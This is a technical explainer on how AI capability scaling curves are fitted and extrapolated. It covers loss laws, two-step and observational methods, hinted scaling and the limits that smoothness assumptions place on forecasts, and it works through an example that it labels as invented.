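# How far AI capability scaling curves can be extrapolated when their smoothness is unknown

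## What does it mean to extrapolate a capability scaling curve?

A capability scaling curve relates the performance of AI models to their scale. Researchers test models of several sizes, plot each model's result against an input such as the amount of computation used in training, and fit a formula to the points. Extrapolating the curve means calculating the formula's value at a scale nobody has reached yet. Forecasters assume that the points come from a true relation between input and performance, called the *capability function*, which nobody observes directly. They have only a few measurements of it, each with a small error, and all at smaller scales than the one they want to forecast.

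Developers use such forecasts to plan training runs. They often have to judge what a finished model will be able to do after spending only a fraction of the budget, a problem addressed in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026). A forecast that is too high leads them to spend money on a disappointing run, and one that is too low leads them to pass over a good design. Safety evaluators need forecasts too, because several leading laboratories have frameworks under which a specific dangerous capability triggers stricter precautions, and tests and safeguards take time to build. For governments, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, describes how too little preparation can leave dangerous systems in use without safeguards, while too much can lead to abandoned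 research and compliance costs that favour large incumbents. The losses from too much preparation are diffuse and slow to appear, so planners easily underweight them.

### What goes on the axes

The horizontal axis is usually training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute for the largest models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, according to Sarma and colleagues.

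Another choice is pre-training loss, a language model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. Lower is better. Loss can sit on either axis. As an output it follows compute rather regularly: Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, write the relation as

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

where C is compute, L∞ is the irreducible loss (the level to which the curve falls as scale grows without limit), and A and α are constants that the forecaster estimates. Halving the part of the loss above L∞ takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, put that multiplier at about 90 for one well-known set of estimates, which corresponds to an α of about 0.15. As an input, loss is attractive because it is a step closer to test results than compute is. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale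 Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces how multiple-choice accuracy arises from the model's error on the correct answer through a sequence of transformations. That error belongs to one particular question, though, and an average over a large body of text can hide it.

The third common input is release date, which is public, while compute figures are often secret. But a date combines the effects of bigger budgets, better chips and better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability has been falling about sixfold a year, with estimates from different model families ranging from no fall to fiftyfold. Some researchers therefore use *effective compute*, which multiplies raw compute by the gains in efficiency. Raw compute is also an imperfect measure because further training after pre-training can shift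 a model's test results substantially without any change in pre-training compute (*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, 2026).

After loss, the most familiar measure on the vertical axis is accuracy, the share of a benchmark's questions that a model answers correctly. Accuracy is easy to understand, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score too close to the top to be distinguished. Accuracy may also span less than the full range from 0 to 100%, because guessing on four-option questions earns about 25% and faulty questions lower the highest achievable score.

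Composite indices try to get around saturation. Ho and colleagues give each model m a capability C_m and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, and assume

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then fast, then levels off. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Because many models appear on several benchmarks, a computer can solve for all the unknowns together, and Ho and colleagues did so with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI maintains, applies the method to 41 benchmarks. The drawbacks are that an index value has no plain meaning by itself and that one number represents coding, mathematics and everything else.

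The 50% time horizon has more intuitive units. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, where length is the time a skilled human needs. It then fits a curve to those rates and reads off the length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, covers many public models but skips some releases, so the plotted series is a selection. One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), warns that people overstate its precision, and that a horizon of several hours does not mean a system can work alone for that long.

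The same progress can look very different on these measures. Fogelson and colleagues discuss a simple case in which a task consists of n independent steps and the model fails each with probability ε. The longest task it completes half the time then has n = ln(0.5)/ln(1 − ε) steps. If the error per step falls from 1% to 0.5%, n rises from 69 to 138. The time horizon doubles, while accuracy per step, already close to its ceiling, rises only from 99% to 99.5%. Anyone who asks whether AI progress is "levelling off" therefore has to specify the measure.

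### Why logarithms and log-odds

Compute spans so many factors of ten that an ordinary axis would crowd all but the largest models together at one end. A logarithmic axis gives every factor of ten the same width. It also turns some common relations into straight lines, which are the easiest to fit and to check by eye. A power law, in which multiplying the input by a constant multiplies the output by a constant, becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. A time horizon that doubles at regular intervals becomes a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic.

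Accuracy needs different treatment because it is bounded at both 0% and 100%. Analysts usually convert an accuracy p to its log-odds (or logit), ln(p/(1 − p)), which is −2.2 at 10%, 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts missing benchmark scores, includes this transformation among its options because it maps a bounded range onto an unbounded one and spreads out scores near both ends. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the log-odds, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. Giving the second change more weight seems appropriate if one cares about errors, since it halves them. A score of exactly 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds, so analysts first move such scores slightly inward.

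There is also an empirical reason. Benchmark accuracy, plotted against the logarithm of compute, tends to look like a sigmoid, and log-odds turn the standard sigmoid into a straight line. Fogelson and colleagues offer an explanation of the S-shape. Suppose an answer needs T pieces of text, and the model gets each one right with probability e^(−L), where L is the part of the loss that scale can remove. If the pieces were independent, accuracy would be e^(−LT), and putting in the power law for L gives

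accuracy = exp(−A·T·C^(−α)).

Plotted against log C, this is an S-shaped curve, but converting accuracy to log-odds does not quite straighten it. The log-odds rise, per unit of ln C, by about 2.4α where accuracy is 12%, by 1.4α at 50%, and by close to α near the top. If the argument held exactly, the line would become gradually less steep as models improve. The argument is hard to take literally because the pieces of an answer are not independent, but it shows that straightness in log-odds is an assumption about shape. That assumption also fails at the bottom of a four-option multiple-choice test, where guessing holds the log-odds near −1.1 however small the model.

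### A running example

The data in this example are invented. A benchmark has 200 questions with free-form answers, so guessing scores close to zero. Five models have the scores below, and the task is to forecast the score of a model trained with 10^28 operations, a hundred times the compute of the largest model so far. If training compute keeps growing at its historical rate of fourfold to sixfold a year, such a model is about three years away.

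| Training compute (operations) | Accuracy | Log-odds | Sampling error of the log-odds | Fitted straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 11.9% | −2.0 | 0.22 | −2.06 |
| 10^23 | 16.8% | −1.6 | 0.19 | −1.57 |
| 10^24 | 25.0% | −1.1 | 0.16 | −1.08 |
| 10^25 | 33.2% | −0.7 | 0.15 | −0.59 |
| 10^26 | 50.0% | 0.0 | 0.14 | −0.10 |
| 10^28 | ? | ? | | 0.88 (70.7%) |

(The log-odds are round numbers for convenience, so the percentages do not match whole numbers of questions.)

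The last column uses a line fitted by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line. The line passes through the average log-odds, −1.08, at 10^24 and rises by 0.49 for each factor of ten. At 10^28 it reaches −1.08 + 4 × 0.49 = 0.88, and converting back from log-odds gives 1/(1 + e^(−0.88)), or 70.7%.

A straight line through the raw percentages would have given 64.4%. That line also gives impossible scores, falling below zero at 10^21 operations and passing 100% before 10^32. The log-odds line always stays between 0% and 100%, which is a good reason to prefer it but isn't evidence that 70.7% is correct.

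### Interpolation, extrapolation and two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose someone asks instead about a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations. This is interpolation, because the point lies between observations. The line gives about 30%, but it hardly matters here, because if more compute never makes the best available model worse, the answer has to lie between 25.0% and 33.2%, give or take some noise. Fogelson and colleagues defend that assumption on the ground that a developer can always discard a worse model and keep the earlier one. At 10^28 operations, there is no observation at higher compute to set an upper limit, so the same assumption only places the score between 50% and 100%. The forecaster can narrow that range further only by relying on beliefs about the curve.

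How far the curve is extended also matters. Here it is extended by two factors of ten, from data that span four. For comparison, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted formulas to runs of between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 operations, a span of 3.3 factors of ten. It then predicted the accuracy of held-out runs up to 6.7 times larger, or about 0.8 of a factor of ten, with an average error below three percentage points. That is a good result, but it is little evidence of how accurate a hundredfold extrapolation would be.

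Measurement noise is one of two things that can make the forecast wrong. With 200 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 50% will typically score about 3.5 percentage points above or below that by chance, which is 0.14 in log-odds. No point in the table misses the line by more than 0.11, so noise alone could explain every deviation. If the straight line is the right form, the standard error from noise grows from 0.08 at 10^24, in the middle of the data, to 0.22 at 10^28, where the 95% range is about 61% to 79%. Zhao and Ren draw the same widening band for loss forecasts, and they too note that it holds only given the assumed formula.

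The other is uncertainty about the curve's shape, which more questions would not remove. With 20,000 questions, the sampling error would shrink tenfold, and the line's value at 10^28 would have a margin of error of less than a point either way. Scores that precise would also show whether the five models lie on a line, but not how the curve continues beyond 10^26.

Published intervals often cover only the noise in the data. Ho and colleagues find that the best models' capability has risen by 0.55 index units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67, and extend that line three years ahead. They mention that growth in compute might slow down, or that AI systems might speed up AI research. Either would change the slope, but the interval covers only uncertainty about the past slope.

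Real data can also contain an error that affects every point, but some more than others. In a post on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in its statistical model lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less. An error like that tilts the whole curve, and it is largest in the points nearest the forecast.

Extrapolation is easier on the invented benchmark because the models already score above zero. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) argues that extrapolation works best for tasks that AI can perform at some minimal level, and badly for tasks it cannot do at all. Erdil's example is a 2016 table of what AI could do, which included neither programming nor question answering. If all five models had scored zero, a line through their scores would have predicted zero forever. Erdil instead reasons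 from the human brain's computing needs. This requires guesses too, such as the probability of finding the right algorithm, but his objection to extrapolating from tasks AI cannot do at all still seems right.

### Smoothness and complexity

In the example, log-odds rose by 0.4, 0.5, 0.4 and then 0.7 per factor of ten. The steeper last step might be the start of an acceleration, or it might be luck, since its sampling error is about 0.2. The score at 10^28 would be 80.2% if the curve kept climbing at 0.7 per factor of ten, and 50% if it went flat immediately after 10^26. To choose between these forecasts, or to rule either out, a forecaster has to assume something about how sharply the curve may bend after the last observation. *Smoothness* here means a limit on how fast the curve, or its slope, may change.

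Knowing only that the curve is smooth does not help much. Fogelson and colleagues require performance to be differentiable in compute, meaning that the curve has no breaks or corners, but they note that even sharp jumps can meet this requirement. A curve could turn upwards just after 10^26 and reach 95% by 10^27 without ever having a corner. Sarma and colleagues say that trend extrapolation "assumes continuity" and so cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus, but the forecast requires a numerical limit on how much the slope can change, which cannot be determined from the five scores alone.

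*Complexity* concerns which shapes the forecaster was willing to fit. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, a slope and a height, and can only continue at a constant rate, whatever the data look like. A power law with a floor has three. A formula with five can pass through all five data points exactly, which leaves no error for judging the fit. Counting adjustable numbers is only a rough guide, since the line through the percentages and the line through the log-odds have two each but differ by six percentage points at 10^28. Knowing that the curve measures AI capability doesn't settle which shape to fit either. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) calls the diversity of scaling behaviours a major obstacle to extrapolation, because performance on different tasks can follow different shapes as models grow.

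Smoothness is a property of the capability function, while complexity is a property of the formula the forecaster chooses to fit to it. The two are easy to confuse because simple formulas usually produce gentle curves. But a straight line can fit the first five points very well even if the function bends sharply just after them.

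## Which methods turn scaling data into forecasts, and what does each assume?

The straight line in the running example predicts a benchmark score directly from compute. Forecasters may instead predict only a model's loss, convert the predicted loss into a score, or infer the score from the model's results on other benchmarks. They use these less direct methods because loss follows compute more regularly than scores do, and small models often score too close to zero to show any trend. But every method requires parts of training and testing to stay the same between the measured models and the future one, and several of those parts have changed since 2024.

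### Extrapolating loss from a ladder of small models

To forecast loss, a developer trains a *scaling ladder*, a planned series of small models of increasing size, fits a formula to their losses and calculates its value for the intended large model. The usual formula comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models and wrote the loss as

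L(N, D) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the pieces of text it trains on. E is the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of text itself. The N term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the D term is the loss added by limited training. People often call this the Chinchilla formula, after the 70-billion-parameter model that the same researchers trained to test their conclusions.

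Training takes roughly C = 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade model size N against training text D. Minimizing L under that constraint makes the best N grow as C^(β/(α+β)), and both penalties then shrink as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). This gives the power law with a floor that relates loss to compute alone.

The fitting procedure starts from the residual of each run, r = ln(predicted loss) − ln(observed loss). A residual of 0.01 means that the formula misses by about 1%. The forecaster then looks for the five constants that minimize the sum of the *Huber losses* of all the residuals:

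H(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ(|r| − δ/2) if |r| > δ

Least squares would let a few badly fitting runs dominate, because it squares every miss. Hoffmann and colleagues chose δ = 0.001, so any miss above 0.1% counts roughly in proportion to its size. They found that larger values of δ made the formula fit the smallest runs too closely and predict larger runs badly. The search for the minimum can also get stuck in a poor local solution, so they ran it from 4,500 starting points and kept the best result. These points were every combination of five values each for α, β and ln E and six each for ln A and ln B.

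Their own fit went wrong all the same. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs from a published figure and repeated the procedure. They got different constants:

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit | 1.693 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 |
| Repeated fit | 1.817 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

The original researchers confirmed that this happened because they had averaged the Huber losses over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the values so small that the search stopped early. This also explains why their confidence intervals were so narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

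The two sets of constants give quite different forecasts. For a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its text, and so a hundred times its compute, the original constants give a loss of 1.81 and the repeated fit gives 1.89. The original forecast is below the repeated fit's floor, a level that no amount of compute could reach. Halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 90 times as much compute under the original constants, but about 50 times as much under the repeated fit.

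No experiment can measure the floor, E, because it is the loss of an infinitely large model trained on infinite text. The losses in the published figure start at about 2.0, so both estimates of E are already extrapolations. We cannot test from these data whether E, α and β stay the same beyond the largest run. Even within the original data, the points curved when Hoffmann and colleagues plotted the lowest loss for each budget on logarithmic axes, and lines through the smallest, middle and largest third of the points led to different predictions. They left the curvature for future work. Several sets of constants may also fit almost equally well, a problem that *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) examines.

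*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tests the formula on runs with up to 1,024 times the compute of the runs used to fit it. The average prediction error, measured by Huber loss, is about ten times as large on the new runs, which corresponds to a typical error of just under 1% inside the fitted range and about 10% outside it. An error of 10% is large because, according to the repeated fit, further scaling could reduce Chinchilla's loss by at most 8%.

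The Chinchilla formula also treats the penalties for size and text as independent. This assumption can greatly increase forecast error or hardly matter, depending on which training runs are used for fitting. *Skaling* (2026) compares the formula with one in which the penalties interact. The two have similar errors at the most distant points, 2.5 and 2.3, when fitted to a full grid of runs. But when they are fitted to only an L-shaped part of the grid, the Chinchilla formula's error rises to 9.8, while the other's is 1.6.

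The formula has done better at its original task of dividing a compute budget between model size and training text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that this guidance still holds under various changes to the analysis. The task also leaves more room for error. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) observes that at large budgets, moderate departures from the best model size hardly change the loss.

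A loss forecast assumes that the architecture, data and training recipe stay fixed. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applies the same procedure to diffusion models, which generate text by a different process. Their best size and best amount of training text grow at the same rates as for ordinary language models, but they need 2.2 to 6.7 times as much text as the Chinchilla results prescribe. Forecasts also depend on how the curve is fitted. For language models of chemistry, *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports that including runs whose loss was still falling made the fit unstable. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 scaling-law papers, concludes that no known set of precautions guarantees a good fit.

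One condition that has become harder to meet is fresh text. The Chinchilla formula assumes that a model sees each piece of text once, but developers are running short of new text and increasingly repeat what they have. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, tested how well the formula predicts roughly the most expensive tenth of runs from the cheaper ones. It typically missed by 2.3% on Chinchilla's own runs and by 9.3% on a set that included repeated text. They propose

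L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h), with h = a·N^(−α) + b·T^(−β) + c·N^γ·D^(−δ)

where T counts all the text a model sees, D counts only the distinct text, and L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The last term in h describes overfitting, in which a large model memorizes a small body of text and predicts new text worse. This formula had the lowest error in 16 of 18 comparisons. It needs eight fitted constants instead of five, and Bryant and Liu state that a fit still holds only for one architecture, one source of data and one training recipe.

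### From compute to loss, and from loss to accuracy

*Two-step prediction* forecasts a model's loss, then uses a second formula to convert that loss into accuracy, because a developer can't tell from a loss forecast alone which questions the model will answer correctly. Meta used this method before training its largest Llama 3 model.

1. Meta trained small models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 operations and found the best model size for each budget.
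2. It measured how much probability these models gave to the correct answers on a benchmark, ARC Challenge, which is a kind of loss specific to that benchmark. It fitted a straight line to this loss against the logarithm of compute.
3. It fitted a sigmoid that relates the same loss to accuracy.
4. It extended the line to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the budget of the large model, and put the resulting loss into the sigmoid.

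The forecast was only slightly too low, which is impressive for an extrapolation over about 3.6 orders of magnitude, although the report shows this for only one benchmark. In step 3, Meta also used its older Llama 2 models, which had more training compute than the small models and so covered a higher part of the sigmoid. The Llama 2 models had different training data and a different tokenizer. Including them assumes that models from both generations have the same accuracy at the same loss.

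Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested the method on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Their ladder had 16 models, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and cost less than 1% of the compute of the two target models, which had 7 and 13 billion. They kept the architecture and the mixture of training data the same throughout. For the loss on correct answers they used the Chinchilla formula, and for accuracy a sigmoid that one can write as

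accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

where a, b, k and L₀ are fitted constants (L₀ here marks the middle of the sigmoid). The forecasts for both target models were within two percentage points on four of the benchmarks. Over all eight, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger.

How much an error in the predicted loss matters depends on the steepness of the sigmoid. If accuracy can range from 0 to 100%, the log-odds equal k(L₀ − L), and a small error ΔL in the loss changes the accuracy p by about

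Δp ≈ −k·p(1 − p)·ΔL

The product p(1 − p) is largest at 50% and shrinks towards both ends. In the running example, suppose that k = 5 and L₀ = 1, and that the fitted loss falls in a straight line from 1.41 at 10^22 operations to 0.82 at 10^28. The two steps then give a log-odds of 0.88 and an accuracy of 70.7%, the same as the direct line. If the true curve instead flattens towards a floor and the loss at 10^28 is 0.90, the log-odds would be 0.5 and the accuracy 62.2%, so a 9% error in the loss makes the accuracy forecast 8.5 percentage points too high. For a model with a forecast of 95%, the same error in the loss would make the forecast only about two points too high.

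The ladder results show a similar contrast. Bhagia and colleagues' predictions for the 13-billion-parameter target were off by 18.5% for loss but only 4.7% for accuracy on the CommonsenseQA benchmark. On ARC Challenge, they were off by 9.4% for loss and 17.5% for accuracy. Differences in steepness can produce this pattern, although errors in the two formulas may also have partly cancelled out on CommonsenseQA.

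The assumption about the upper part of the sigmoid can't be checked against the data, because it covers losses lower than any in the fit. Bhagia and colleagues added an imaginary model with zero loss and 100% accuracy, because otherwise the fit could break down on benchmarks where all the small models did badly. It's a reasonable guess that a model with zero loss would answer every question correctly, but faulty questions can make this false, and the added point doesn't determine how accuracy rises as loss falls toward zero.

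Some researchers have therefore looked for a better intermediate measure than loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* extrapolates the ARC Challenge accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter model from earlier to later stages of its training. The typical error was 13 percentage points for an exponential formula based on loss, 7 points for a sigmoid based on loss, and 2 points for a fit based on a proxy metric. Forecasting within a single training run is easier than forecasting the performance of a larger model.

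The slope of a scaling curve can also depend on whether the models have gone through *annealing*, a last phase of training on a small amount of high-quality data. Bhagia and colleagues tested their forecasts on models that had not yet gone through it. When Meta tried annealing with practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks, the scores of a model with 8 billion parameters improved by 24.0% and 6.4%, but those of a model with 405 billion barely changed. A curve through annealed models would therefore be flatter than one through the same models before annealing.

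### Observational scaling laws

Few researchers can afford to train a series of models of increasing size, and most families of public models come in only three to five sizes. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead combine about a hundred public models from different developers. Two models with equal training compute can have very different scores if one developer used better data or methods. To account for this, Ruan and colleagues assume that a few underlying capabilities determine all the scores, and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into these capabilities.

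For model m from family f, with training compute C_m, the method has three equations:

B_(i,m) ≈ γ_i·S_m
S_m ≈ θ_f·ln C_m + ν_f
ln(p_m/(1 − p_m)) ≈ β·S_m + α

B_(i,m) is model m's result on the i-th of several standard benchmarks, S_m is a short list of the model's capability factors, and p_m is the model's accuracy on the task of interest. γ_i and β are lists of weights, one for each factor.

The first equation comes from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. Ruan and colleagues applied it to 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. One factor, roughly a weighted average of all eight scores, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Adding two more factors, which gave extra weight to reasoning and programming, raised the total to about 97%.

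The second equation describes a straight line for each family. These lines explained over 90% of the variation in the main factor, but this is only weak evidence for the equation, because a line through three to five steadily rising points nearly always fits well. The third equation uses all the models together, so it draws on far more data than a curve for a single family.

Ruan and colleagues also convert the result back into compute by calculating how much a reference family, Llama 2, would need to match a given model. In the running example, suppose the five models are the reference family and a model from another developer has a predicted log-odds of 0.39. The fitted line reaches 0.39 at 10^27 operations, so that is the model's equivalent compute, even if its developer used only a tenth as much.

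Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10^22 operations and predicting the results of 30 larger ones. On tasks that other researchers had described as emerging suddenly with scale, predictions from the capability factors had much smaller errors than predictions from compute. Using data from considerably weaker models, the method also predicted GPT-4's results on tests of *agents*, systems that act over many steps. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them against 20 models released by September, again with good results. This is better evidence than a fit to known data because the formulas were published in advance, but four months is a short time.

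The third equation requires the model's capability factors, which come from its benchmark scores. If the model already exists, its results on benchmarks that are cheap to run can predict its result on an expensive one. If it doesn't exist yet, the forecaster has to extrapolate the factors from compute, but θ_f and ν_f are unknown for a family that nobody has trained. A forecast years ahead therefore depends on a guess about a future developer's efficiency.

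The data also cannot show whether the same factors, with the same weights, will determine the scores of models stronger than any in the sample. The method would miss a new skill that the eight benchmarks don't measure. Its main advantage over a ladder is that architecture and training data can differ between families. The set of benchmarks and the way of testing have to stay fixed, which has been difficult since 2024 because older benchmarks keep saturating.

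### Regressing a score directly on compute or date

The direct method needs only the equation from the running example:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b·log₁₀ C

In that example b was 0.49. The evidence is mixed on whether skipping the intermediate loss makes forecasts worse. When Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy directly from model size and the amount of training text, their average error exceeded 30 percentage points. The direct fits in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* were much more accurate, but they extrapolated much less far. Bhagia and colleagues were forecasting models with about 80 and 200 times the compute of their largest ladder model.

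Direct regression fails most obviously when small models score close to zero, because almost any steep curve can fit near-zero scores. In an extreme example from *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), a sigmoid fitted to the two smallest models of one family predicted a score of almost 100% on a mathematics competition for a model that actually scored 12%.

Their remedy is to give the models hints. In one version, the model sees the first part of a worked solution. In another it sees the whole solution with some words hidden, and in a third a stronger model influences its choice of each token. The amount of help, H, can vary continuously, and H = 0 is the original benchmark. They fit one formula to the scores at all levels of help:

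accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L)·σ(β₁·log₁₀ C + β₂·H + β₃))

Here σ is the standard sigmoid, L and A are its lower and upper limits, and F is the weakest models' score. The ratio β₂/β₁ is the number of factors of ten of compute that one unit of help can replace. Small models score well above zero with hints, so these scores provide information about the curve that their ordinary scores don't. Setting H to zero then gives a forecast for the original benchmark.

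The main test used Delphi, which is a public ladder of models, and GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Without hints, the models below 10^22 operations scored between 0.5% and 2%. The version with a stronger model used models with at most 10^20 operations to predict the score of a model with 10^23 operations. The actual score was 25.9%, and the prediction was within three percentage points of it. A direct sigmoid fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and benchmarks, hints based on worked solutions together with the Delphi results reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

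This method is probably the most promising recent improvement for benchmarks that small models cannot do, but some of the evidence for it is thin. Delphi was the only true ladder among the five families. The Delphi forecasts with a stronger model had an average error of 3.3 points when the researchers trained several copies of most models, and 10.2 points when they trained one copy of each. The two types of hint that use worked solutions gave Delphi forecasts that were well off in opposite directions, and only their average did well. The method also assumes that the exchange rate between help and compute stays the same for larger models working without help, which results from small models cannot confirm.

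With release date on the horizontal axis, the equation becomes ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b·t, where t is time in years. The slope b combines the effects of growing compute and better algorithms. If training compute grows fourfold to sixfold a year (0.60 to 0.78 factors of ten), the log-odds in the running example would rise by 0.29 to 0.38 a year. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given result sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the rise would be 0.68 to 0.76. Extending the trend assumes that the combined pace of progress stays the same, even if some sources slow down. A steady pace in past scores doesn't guarantee that it will continue. METR's time-horizon trend is also a regression on date, but it uses task length instead of accuracy.

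### Reasoning training and inference compute

The ladder methods above predict models at the end of pre-training. Developers now put much more work into what comes afterwards, especially *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, studied this with models of between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters and over 50,000 mathematics problems. They describe the share of test problems that a model fails, ℓ, by

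ln ℓ = −k(N)·ln X + E(N), with k(N) = K/(1 + N₀/N)

X is the compute or data spent on reinforcement learning, E(N) is a constant for each model size, and K and N₀ are constants for the whole family. Larger models learn faster, but their learning speed k(N) can never exceed K, and the gains became small above 32 billion parameters. Constants estimated from models of up to 32 billion parameters predicted well how efficiently the largest model learned.

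Reasoning training seems to have its own scaling curve, separate from the one for pre-training compute. Two models with equal pre-training compute can have quite different scores if one has had more reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues found that the improvement was narrow, with steady gains on other mathematics tests, marginal gains on programming and science, and losses on logic puzzles for the larger models. Applying a single correction for reasoning training to every benchmark would therefore be wrong. Their formula also sets no floor on the failure rate, so it implies that the rate approaches zero with enough training, which can't be tested.

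*Inference compute*, the computation a model uses while answering, also complicates forecasts. Ruan and colleagues fitted separate curves to the same models on GSM8K with and without *chain-of-thought* prompting, which makes a model write out its reasoning first. Chain-of-thought produced a much steeper curve, while taking the most common of five such answers added less. *Elicitation*, the way a model's abilities are drawn out, thus affects the curve's slope as well as its height.

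In the running example, the smallest model scores 11.9% with one attempt per question. With ten independent attempts and a perfect checker to pick out any correct answer, it could score up to 72%, slightly more than the forecast for a model with a million times its training compute. That maximum assumes every question is equally hard for the model. Real models tend to fail the same questions repeatedly, so the actual gain would be smaller. Even so, scores with different numbers of attempts shouldn't be combined in one curve.

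These changes don't invalidate a forecast of pre-training loss, but they make it less informative about the finished model. They damage two-step prediction more, because reasoning training can raise accuracy without changing pre-training loss. An observational law can include reasoning models through their benchmark scores, provided the old relation between those scores and the target task still holds. A regression on date includes the new methods automatically, so it stays current, but a one-time gain from reasoning training can look like a permanently faster trend.

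| Method | Inputs | Fitted form | Assumption the data cannot test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss extrapolation | Parameters, amount of text and loss of ladder models | L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β) | The floor and both exponents stay the same beyond the largest run |
| Two-step prediction | Compute (or parameters and text), loss on correct answers, accuracy | A line or power law for loss, then a sigmoid from loss to accuracy | The sigmoid continues as fitted at losses lower than any measured, and holds for the finished model |
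| Observational scaling law | Scores of many public models, and compute where known | Capability factors linear in ln C within a family; log-odds linear in the factors | The same factors and weights determine the scores of stronger models |
| Direct regression on compute | Compute and score | Log-odds = a + b·log₁₀ C | The slope stays the same at higher compute |
| Hinted scaling law | Compute, amount of help and score | Sigmoid in log₁₀ C and H, with a floor | Help and compute keep the same exchange rate for larger models without help |
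| Direct regression on date | Release date and score | Log-odds = a + b·t | All sources of progress together keep up their past pace |

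## How do smoothness assumptions limit where a curve can go?

A forecaster has to assume something about the region beyond the largest model, because infinitely many curves fit the same measurements. In the running example, let x be the base-10 logarithm of compute, so that the five models lie at x = 22 to 26 and the forecast is for x = 28. Suppose that some smooth curve passes through all five points and reaches a log-odds of 0.88, or 70.7%, at x = 28. We can add the following term to it, with any constant c:

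c·(x − 22)(x − 23)(x − 24)(x − 25)(x − 26)

The term is zero at all five observed scales, so the new curve passes through the same points. At x = 28 the product is 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 720. With c = 0.01 the predicted score rises to 99.97%, and with c = −0.01 it falls to 0.2%. Between 10^22 and 10^26 operations the term changes the log-odds by at most 0.04, well below the sampling error.

Testing more models within the same range would not solve the problem. A function that is zero up to x = 26 and equals e^(−1/(x − 26)) after that has no break or corner. Adding a multiple of it to the capability curve changes the forecast but not the curve in the observed range, so even perfect knowledge of the curve up to 10^26 would not determine its value at 10^28.

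The problem remains when only two candidate curves are left. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, consider n measurements with normally distributed errors of standard deviation s, and two curves whose typical (root-mean-square) difference over the observed range is d. They prove that no test can guarantee a probability of picking the true curve higher than

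Φ(√n·d/(2s))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This limit applies to any way of choosing with data from that range, including cross-validation, which fits each curve to part of the data and tests it on the rest.

With c = 0.001, the extra term raises the forecast from 70.7% to 83.2%, yet the two curves typically differ by only 0.002 in log-odds over the observed range. Even with 100 models over that range instead of five, each with a sampling error of 0.15, the best possible test would pick the right curve 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Reaching 90% would take about 40,000 models.

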